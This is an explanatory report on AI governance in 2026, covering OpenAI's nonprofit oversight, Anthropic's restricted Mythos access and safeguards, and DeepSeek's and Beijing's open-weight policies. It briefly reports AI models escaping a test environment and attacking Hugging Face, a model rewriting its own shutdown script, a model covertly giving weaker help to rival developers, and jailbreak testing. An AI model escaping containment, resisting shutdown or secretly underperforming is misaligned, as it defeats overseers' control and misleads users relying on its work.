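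OpenAI chose a structure in which a nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft offered him a job, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

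Brockman now blames Altman's removal on interpersonal tensions that the company had failed to deal with. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because the employees and the main investor could leave it in charge of an almost empty company. The formal powers of the nonprofit, which OpenAI points to today, may also be hard to use in practice.

#### What the Foundation can do

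In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The directors must decide safety and security issues based only on the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not on shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

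Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, examined how this was working in early September 2026 and found that the committee had used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of real oversight than anything in OpenAI's statements of principle, although the company hasn't said which models the committee delayed or why.

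The campaign also found several weaknesses. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it had any staff to help the part-time committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization".

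A hacking incident showed why staff might matter. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier problems.

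The committee's task was also harder because OpenAI had not finished writing the rules. OpenAI had said in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, that it would update the document before any model reached a critical level. It had not done so when it rated Astra critical, so it was still working out the safeguards. OpenAI had, however, said in August that it would slow its training while it wrote new safeguards.

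The Foundation also has a financial stake worth close to $200 billion by the campaign's estimate. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The restructuring made this money easier to spend, but it also removed a cap on investors' profits that would have limited their influence if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, so the campaign wants it to confirm that the Foundation and the safety committee will keep their powers afterwards.

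#### What Microsoft can do

OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft a licence only to technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In theory, this would keep the most important technology under the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI has given up the AGI clause in its agreement with Microsoft in two steps. The October 2025 agreement required an expert panel to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Lockwood notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026, the two companies agreed that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) concluded from this wording that the AGI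 clause no longer applied.

OpenAI gained some independence in return. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, the total revenue OpenAI must share is capped, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Amazon has separately said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Customers will still be buying OpenAI's models, but they will have more places to buy them, which is a modest gain for competition.

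The loss of the clause matters more for the original mission. When OpenAI launched Astra, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Under the old terms, his statement might have started an argument about whether Microsoft should lose its rights, but it has no effect on those rights now.

#### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had taken his donations for a charity and built a business to enrich themselves. In May 2026, after 11 days of testimony and arguments, a jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

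The jury did not decide whether the founders had broken their promises. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He is right that the court did not clear OpenAI of his accusations, but it didn't find them true either. The result left OpenAI's new structure in place.

### Principles that suit the business

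The Decoder reads the principles as a justification for what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. OpenAI wants to buy vast amounts of computing power and build data centres around the world, and Altman's principle of universal prosperity gives it a reason to do both. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the 2018 charter focused more on safety and long-term risks, and suggests that OpenAI's new opposition to concentrated power could be a response to political pressure and the threat of regulation.

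Critics are also suspicious of the promise of democratic decisions, because people at OpenAI spend a lot of money trying to influence those decisions. Brockman has been the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours the AI industry, according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026). The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who also helped write the Not For Private Gain report, complained that the fund was attacking politicians for policies that OpenAI now endorsed.

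Goldman's article is about a separate policy paper that OpenAI published in April, which included ideas such as public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said these changes would be so hard to achieve politically that the paper provided "cover for regulatory nihilism". But Calvin thought its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good.

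Altman admits that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small, but says it does so because AI has to become much cheaper before everyone can have it. He also writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". Brockman says that no existing kind of corporation fits what OpenAI is trying to do, and that its mission has stayed the same throughout the changes to its structure.

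The argument about computing power is good, because a billion people can't use a model without data centres to run it, even if OpenAI profits from building them. But a company that only wanted to grow would build them too, so the spending is weak evidence of whether OpenAI believes its principles. Decisions where it gave something up are better evidence. OpenAI slowed Astra's release when competitors were about to launch their own models, and its safety committee delayed other releases, but these decisions were about safety. Cases where OpenAI gave up control of a leading model so that other people could have more power are harder to find.

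## Why does Anthropic restrict access to its strongest models?

Anthropic gives two main reasons. It says some of its models' abilities, especially in hacking and biology, are too dangerous to release before defenders have had time to prepare. It also thinks democracies must keep a lead in AI over authoritarian states, above all China. Acting on either reason gives Anthropic a lot of power over who can use its models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that companies like his are dangerous too.

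In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks AI companies after authoritarian governments as "the next tier of risk" among actors who might misuse powerful AI. They run the data centres, know the most about the models and could influence the tens or hundreds of millions of people who use their products. He calls this "somewhat awkward" for him to say, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him adding that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

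### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw, but an attacker can exploit it straight away. A defender has to check that the flaw is real, write a fix and get everyone who runs the software to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker will often be ready first.

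Anthropic expected the head start to be short. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity only three months later.

This partly answers Zuckerberg's claim that computer systems will be safer if everyone has such abilities. He may be right about the long run, once people have used AI to repair the old flaws, but Anthropic is worried about the months before that. His proposal to show the government unfinished models early implies that defenders need some time.

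By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The makers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 have so far received a high or critical rating. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners.

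But finding flaws is now easier than verifying and repairing them, which people still have to do. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a wider effort called the Cyber Mission and conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects and providing engineers to help the people who protect power grids and water systems.

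If repairs take a long time, defenders need a longer head start, which is a reason to restrict the model for longer. But Anthropic can't make rivals wait, so its restrictions could never give defenders all the time they needed. A long list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous if somebody steals it.

### One model, two levels of access

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

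Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It removed the cybersecurity classifiers for Glasswing partners and planned to remove the biology and chemistry ones for a small number of life scientists.

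Most of the public therefore got Anthropic's strongest model most of the time. Security researchers and biologists lost the most access. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its new models had outperformed specialised systems at a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and acknowledged that the safeguards were broader than it would like.

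The safeguards did fairly well in early tests. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it tries to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them. Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users over a reported jailbreak, and the company temporarily withdrew both models from everyone.

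The decision to release Fable came quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release, but one week later it said they were ready. It had also confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

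There may be an innocent explanation, such as final tests that went well that week. But outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's judgement that the model was now safe enough to sell, and Anthropic stood to make a lot of money from selling it.

#### How Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners because attackers could do enormous damage through their software. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

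Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access through a more formal scheme, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The scheme combines Glasswing with an older programme that gave vetted teams weaker safeguards on other Claude models. All three of its tiers include Mythos.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Tasks such as responding to attacks and analysing malware | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
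| Red Team | The above, plus authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos through two updates. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models on 9 November. Organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the cybersecurity scheme or a similar one for life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

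Anyone who can pay can use Fable 5.2 (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). It costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A lead for democracies

Anthropic made its second argument in a May paper, *2028* (2026). Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse or be too few. Powerful AI could do that work instead. It could also give an army new abilities within weeks of a model's release. The paper therefore argues that democracies should build the best systems first and set the rules for using them.

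The paper argues that China has excellent researchers but too few advanced chips. Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed these routes. The paper describes two ways the world might look in 2028.

- **Democracies lead.** The US has tightened its controls. When an American lab makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety.
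- **China is close behind.** The US has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the government puts them to use faster. Its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI to much of the developing world.

Anthropic wants the government to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment more tightly, make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and promote American AI abroad. In September 2025 it also stopped selling to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, even if the customer operated elsewhere. Amodei has since said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

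That is decent evidence that Anthropic believes its argument. The government policies it wants are weaker evidence, because they would also hurt its competitors and increase sales of Claude.

The fear of automated repression is serious, and it depends only on AI being able to do the work. The paper's claim that a lead would make AI safer is more doubtful. The paper argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to skip safety tests, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. It adds that Chinese labs are already less careful. In one US government test with a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

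But a two-year lead over China would not end the race between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models within about a week of each other in November, and neither timed its release around a Chinese rival. The lead would give the American labs more time for safety work only if they or their government agreed to use it that way, and the paper doesn't explain how they would reach that agreement.

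A lead for "democracies" would also be much narrower than that word suggests, because in the paper's better scenario a small number of labs are at the frontier and "all are based in the US". French and Indian voters can't vote out the American government, and they have even less influence over Anthropic. Elected governments could also use AI to spy on people, as Anthropic recognised when it fell out with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

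The paper supports talking to Chinese experts about safety but says the talks would go best if the US were far ahead. A government with little to bargain with might make concessions, but it might also decide that its best option was to steal the model weights.

### Weaker help for people building rivals

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it also tried to slow down other developers. According to the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and safety tests, Fable would still answer but give less effective help if it detected that somebody was working on frontier language models, for example on the systems used to train them. Unlike the model's other safeguards, this one was invisible to the user.

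Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development overall. It did not want to help other developers build models as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", according to the system card quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical limits would stop people who ignored the terms. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

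Researchers found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes criticism from people who agree on little else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that Anthropic would secretly weaken a tool he used for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when somebody working on Alzheimer's disease needed help with the AI part of the work.

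Anthropic backed down the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said. Fable would now notify users when it refused such a request or passed it to a less capable model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

The critics were right to object to the secrecy. A user who is secretly given worse code instead of a refusal may waste weeks building on it when they could have switched to another model. Secret limits also make it harder to trust the model's other answers. An engineer who got a poor result from Fable would have had to wonder whether the problem was hard or Anthropic had interfered.

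Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits but kept them, and the limits matter more for the distribution of power than the secrecy did. They could affect nearly every organisation trying to build frontier models while touching only 0.03% of traffic, because there are very few such organisations.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while making it worse for others who tried to do the same. He said AI would still advance, and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic's share filing in October strengthened his objection. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

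Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than its competitors', so the world is safer if Anthropic has the best research tools. This may be true for some competitors. But the reply would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic had compared the safeguards, and if developers with good safeguards could get the limits lifted.

### Does Anthropic trust only itself?

Will Brown, of the open-source company Prime Intellect, said the hidden limits felt like Anthropic telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research" (quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*). Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, argued for the same view.

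1. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on having the final say over how people use its models.
2. By weakening Fable for people building rival models, it showed that it thinks nobody else should build them.
3. Anthropic therefore thinks it should have the final say over AI in general.

The second step is not well supported. Companies often refuse to help their competitors without thinking that those competitors shouldn't exist, and Thompson himself says he doesn't begrudge Anthropic that refusal. Anthropic also planned Project Glasswing on the assumption that other companies would soon catch up. It wasn't pleased about that prospect, but it was trying to prepare for a world with several comparably capable models.

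Thompson's better point is that Anthropic's safety policies often suit its business. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It says it needs them to catch attacks spread over many requests, and that it won't train models on them. Thompson notes that the data would be extremely useful for training, and predicts that Anthropic will eventually find a safety reason to use it.

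He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they take the dangers more seriously than anyone else does. This worries him because people who are sure of their own good intentions can convince themselves that many things are justified.

Anthropic's policies have cost it some business. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses problems with data retention in its share filing. Anthropic also gave up its Chinese-owned customers. A company that cared only about money would probably have avoided some of these losses. But this doesn't rebut Thompson's argument, since he already accepts that Anthropic is sincere.

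#### Choosing whom to protect

People could object to Anthropic choosing who got Mythos first even if its motives were perfect. Nobody had elected the company to make that choice, which determined whose software would be repaired before similar models spread.

Anthropic replies that it tried to choose software that a great many people depend on, so most of the people it protected were not its customers. It also consulted the US government. It says the restrictions are temporary and that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

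The first reply is the best one. When a partner repairs a widely used program, people in countries with no partners benefit too. But a criterion based on the number of people affected favours large companies and large countries. Denmark has about six million people, so an attack that shut down its entire power grid would affect far fewer people than the 100 million Anthropic estimated for most partners.

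Consulting the US government gives Anthropic's choice of who gets access some democratic backing, but only from Americans. A bank in Brazil may reasonably dislike that the US government helps decide whether the bank can get the strongest tools to defend itself.

Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would also have been one company's decision, and people with unrepaired software would have had no say in that either. Anthropic could widen access later, but it couldn't have undone attacks that followed a general release. The objection is a good reason to give the choice to a public body with published rules, but a much weaker reason to give everyone the model at once.

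### The Trust and the shareholders

Amodei asked for scrutiny of AI companies. Inside Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, is partly responsible for that scrutiny. The Trust elects most of the directors, and directors can replace a chief executive, so people who wouldn't profit from a risky release could in theory put someone else in charge.

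In practice the Trust's position looks weaker. OpenAI's employees got Altman back only by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's founders and employees could apparently win a similar dispute under the company's rules. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Popular AI notes that founder control could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. It might also protect a decision to delay a dangerous model. But it works only as long as the founders make good decisions. The public would rely on the judgement of seven people, with limited protection if it failed.

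Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Many more people can now own part of Anthropic and share in any profits, but the founders' majority leaves these shareholders very little control.

Outsiders will learn more about Anthropic because it now has to publish regular accounts and describe its risks to investors. But a company trying to attract investors may describe those risks reassuringly. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

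The share price may influence Anthropic even if the shareholders can't outvote the founders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company needs to keep its revenue growing quickly. Employees with shares would lose money if investors reacted badly to a delayed model, and the founders would need those employees' votes to overrule the Trust.

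Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that it must therefore balance its shareholders' interests against developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good. This duty gives directors some legal protection if they give up profit to hold back a dangerous model. It puts much less pressure on them to do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. A hospital that couldn't get Mythos, or that was attacked because Anthropic had released a model too early, could not sue Anthropic under this rule.

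## Why do Chinese developers release model weights, and will they continue?

Anthropic fears that Chinese companies will sell cheap AI to much of the developing world, and these companies already give a lot of it away. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. Most have good commercial reasons to do this, and the Chinese government has so far encouraged them. But the government has drafted export controls on AI, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now has conditions for publishing its strongest models.

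### Why give away an expensive model?

Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, partly because the United States restricts sales to China. A chip that is answering users' questions can't train the next model at the same time. If a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 6,000 to serve its app's users, it has only 4,000 left for research. If it publishes the model's weights, other companies can serve many of those users on their own chips, and the developer still gets credit for the model.

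Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the attention DeepSeek got for R1 showed other Chinese startups how an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Releasing weights also helps them attract foreign customers. A German company may not want to send its documents to a server in China, but it can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers.

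Open weights also push prices down. DeepSeek releases its models mainly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host them and sell access. The hosts then compete with one another, so none of them can charge much more than the model costs to run. This hurts American companies that charge high prices for closed models, and Webster thinks Chinese leaders may welcome the damage while the US is limiting China's access to chips. But competition from other hosts also limits what DeepSeek can charge for its own service.

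Government support is harder to separate from the other reasons. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it contributed substantially to the models' success but was not the only cause, and that the support is not guaranteed to continue. They also think it is still unclear whether the companies' ways of making money from open models will last.

### Which firms keep their best models closed?

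DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) have been the most open of the well-known Chinese developers. They released the weights of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which were among China's strongest models at the time. MiniMax, another startup, released the weights of its M2 model in 2025 and launched a new flagship, M4, in early December 2026.

Alibaba is more selective. It has released the weights of many Qwen models, which people around the world build products on, but it has sold some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. On 4 December TechNode reported that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B. Judging by its name, that model has about 35 billion parameters, far fewer than Meta's Muse Spark Open. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has released the weights of some smaller models but has generally kept its leading Doubao models closed.

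The companies with the most customers of their own are therefore the least open. ByteDance has popular apps and a cloud business, so it doesn't need other companies to distribute its models. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, but free Qwen models may bring it customers who later rent its servers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have more to gain from letting other companies distribute their models.

This suggests that openness is largely a business strategy, which could change. Meta closed its best models around the time it started selling access to them, and a Chinese startup with enough chips and paying customers might do the same. The chip shortage may already be easing. On 2 December, after DeepSeek showed how well its models ran on Chinese hardware, 14 stocks linked to Huawei's AI chips rose by the maximum the exchanges allow in a day, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* from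 Yicai, the Chinese business news outlet that published 刘 (2026).

#### How much do people use them?

Yicai reported on 30 November 2026 that Chinese models were receiving nine times as many calls a week as foreign models and had been ahead for 31 weeks in a row. A call is one request sent to a model, usually by software.

ChatGPT alone has a billion users, so Chinese models probably don't handle nine times as much of the world's AI use. The figure more likely covers a marketplace where software developers, who care a lot about price, choose between models. An agent can also make hundreds of calls to finish one task. But such a count would miss copies that people run on their own computers.

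AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says Chinese models have gained ground abroad since R1 because they are cheap and getting better. A lot of software probably now depends on them. A week before its November figure, Yicai reported that DeepSeek had topped the rankings for five weeks but that the Chinese industry still had to work out how to make money.

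### DeepSeek's three grades

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 says that the company will stick with open weights. Its reasons are similar to Zuckerberg's: outsiders can inspect the models, users can keep their data at home, and nobody has to depend on a single provider. But the policy describes when DeepSeek would keep a model's weights private.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes AI copying or improving itself without permission. A model that does badly on average could still be unusually good at hacking, which an overall score might not show.

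In each area, a model gets one of three grades.

| Grade | How the model compares | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as capable as the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from its ethics committee |
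| L3 | At least as capable as the leading closed models | All of this, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

The red lines are levels of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to the technology news site Zhidx, the tests assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the risk acceptable.

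#### A model that gets all three grades

Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model with its server filters turned off and scores the model's dangerous abilities out of 100. The numbers are invented to show how the policy works, though DeepSeek relies more on expert judgement than on fixed limits.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 60 | 85 | L2 |
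| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 72 | 50 | 70 | L3 |

DeepSeek would decide separately whether to offer the model through its app and API, where its filters could block some dangerous requests.

The two L1 grades wouldn't stop DeepSeek from publishing the weights. The L2 grade for cyberattacks would require it to consider releasing the model in stages and to reduce the risk, preferably with measures that still work after release, such as extra safety training rather than another filter. The L3 grade for loss of control would be enough on its own to keep the weights private, unless DeepSeek could document that the remaining risk was comfortably below the red line. That holds even though the model is, on average, far less capable than the leading closed one.

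#### A threshold that moves

If Moonshot then published a model that scored 75 on cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model would fall from L2 to L1 in that area, although it would be as dangerous as before.

There is a decent argument for this. If attackers can already download a better hacking model, one more probably won't help them much. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. The red lines are meant to be an absolute limit, yet L1 models are exempt from the red-line analysis. Zhidx reports that DeepSeek asks its staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which might help them notice the problem.

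The upper threshold also rises when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, which gives DeepSeek more room to publish its own models without reaching L3. If the American labs slowed down and DeepSeek caught up, more of its models would reach L3 and might stay closed.

#### Who decides at DeepSeek?

At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of any weights graded L2 or L3. Its members come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The people who test a model must be independent of those who manage its release, but everyone whose approval is required may be a DeepSeek employee.

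DeepSeek will release each model with a statement of the risks it tested for and its reasons for releasing the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, so outsiders may have to trust the company on the most important decisions. DeepSeek has let others check some of its work. It commissioned Concordia AI's November tests, which found a model rewriting its own shutdown script.

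Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The worry is fair, but DeepSeek's commercial interests are mixed. Publishing its best model would bring it attention, while keeping the weights private would bring more paying customers to its own service. If DeepSeek one day withholds a model, citing safety, people will find its motives as hard to judge as Anthropic's.

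The policy's status is also somewhat uncertain. On 4 December the news site Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, though users had saved copies. DeepSeek may have removed it only to make corrections. Until the company explains, the saved version is good evidence of its thinking at the time but weaker evidence of the rules it will follow.

Alibaba and Tencent are trying a different approach. Guancha reports that they recently said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that publishing the weights would be safer. This could let more people have a copy of a strong model, though it would also be less useful for defending against attacks.

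### What does Beijing want?

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then spoke of the need to "ensure security and controllability", and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Some observers concluded from the speech that China had committed itself to open weights, but his later points make that less clear.

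Webster argues that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. He points out that the phrase "open source and openness" dates to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, so it isn't a specific promise about weights. The government could easily have stopped companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't, so it presumably thought the risks were acceptable.

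The Chinese government might change its mind about open models. Webster thinks it is more likely to do so if they become good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests. A joint American and British assessment found that recent Chinese models were still well behind in this area. People also often suggest that open models could help dissidents organise against the Communist Party. Webster finds this unlikely, because the government already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

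Officials were already discussing limits before Xi's speech. Since June, the commerce ministry had led private talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators were also consulting chip companies. Officials had not yet decided on any measures.

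#### The October draft

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The AI controls target top-ranked models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), and the ministry says companies could still freely export most AI technology.

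A company's obligations would depend on how its model reaches people abroad. The ministry explained the main cases to the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| It is already public | Outside the controls |
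| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Export licence |

Publishing the weights of a restricted model would therefore count as an export, but the developer would get a licence almost as soon as it applied. After that, anyone abroad could use the public copy without a licence. A Brazilian bank that wanted a private copy of a restricted model might have to wait for Chinese approval if the developer installed it, but not if the developer had already published the weights.

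The draft would restrict exports of AI technology that helps people find software flaws, and ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code. Exporters can normally get a licence only for restricted technologies. A strong general-purpose model could plausibly have both abilities, and the ministry's explanation does not make clear whether publishing such a model would break the ban.

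The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the government apparently hadn't issued final rules by early December. In the meantime, companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. The commerce ministry says registration will help it understand demand and prevent risks (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

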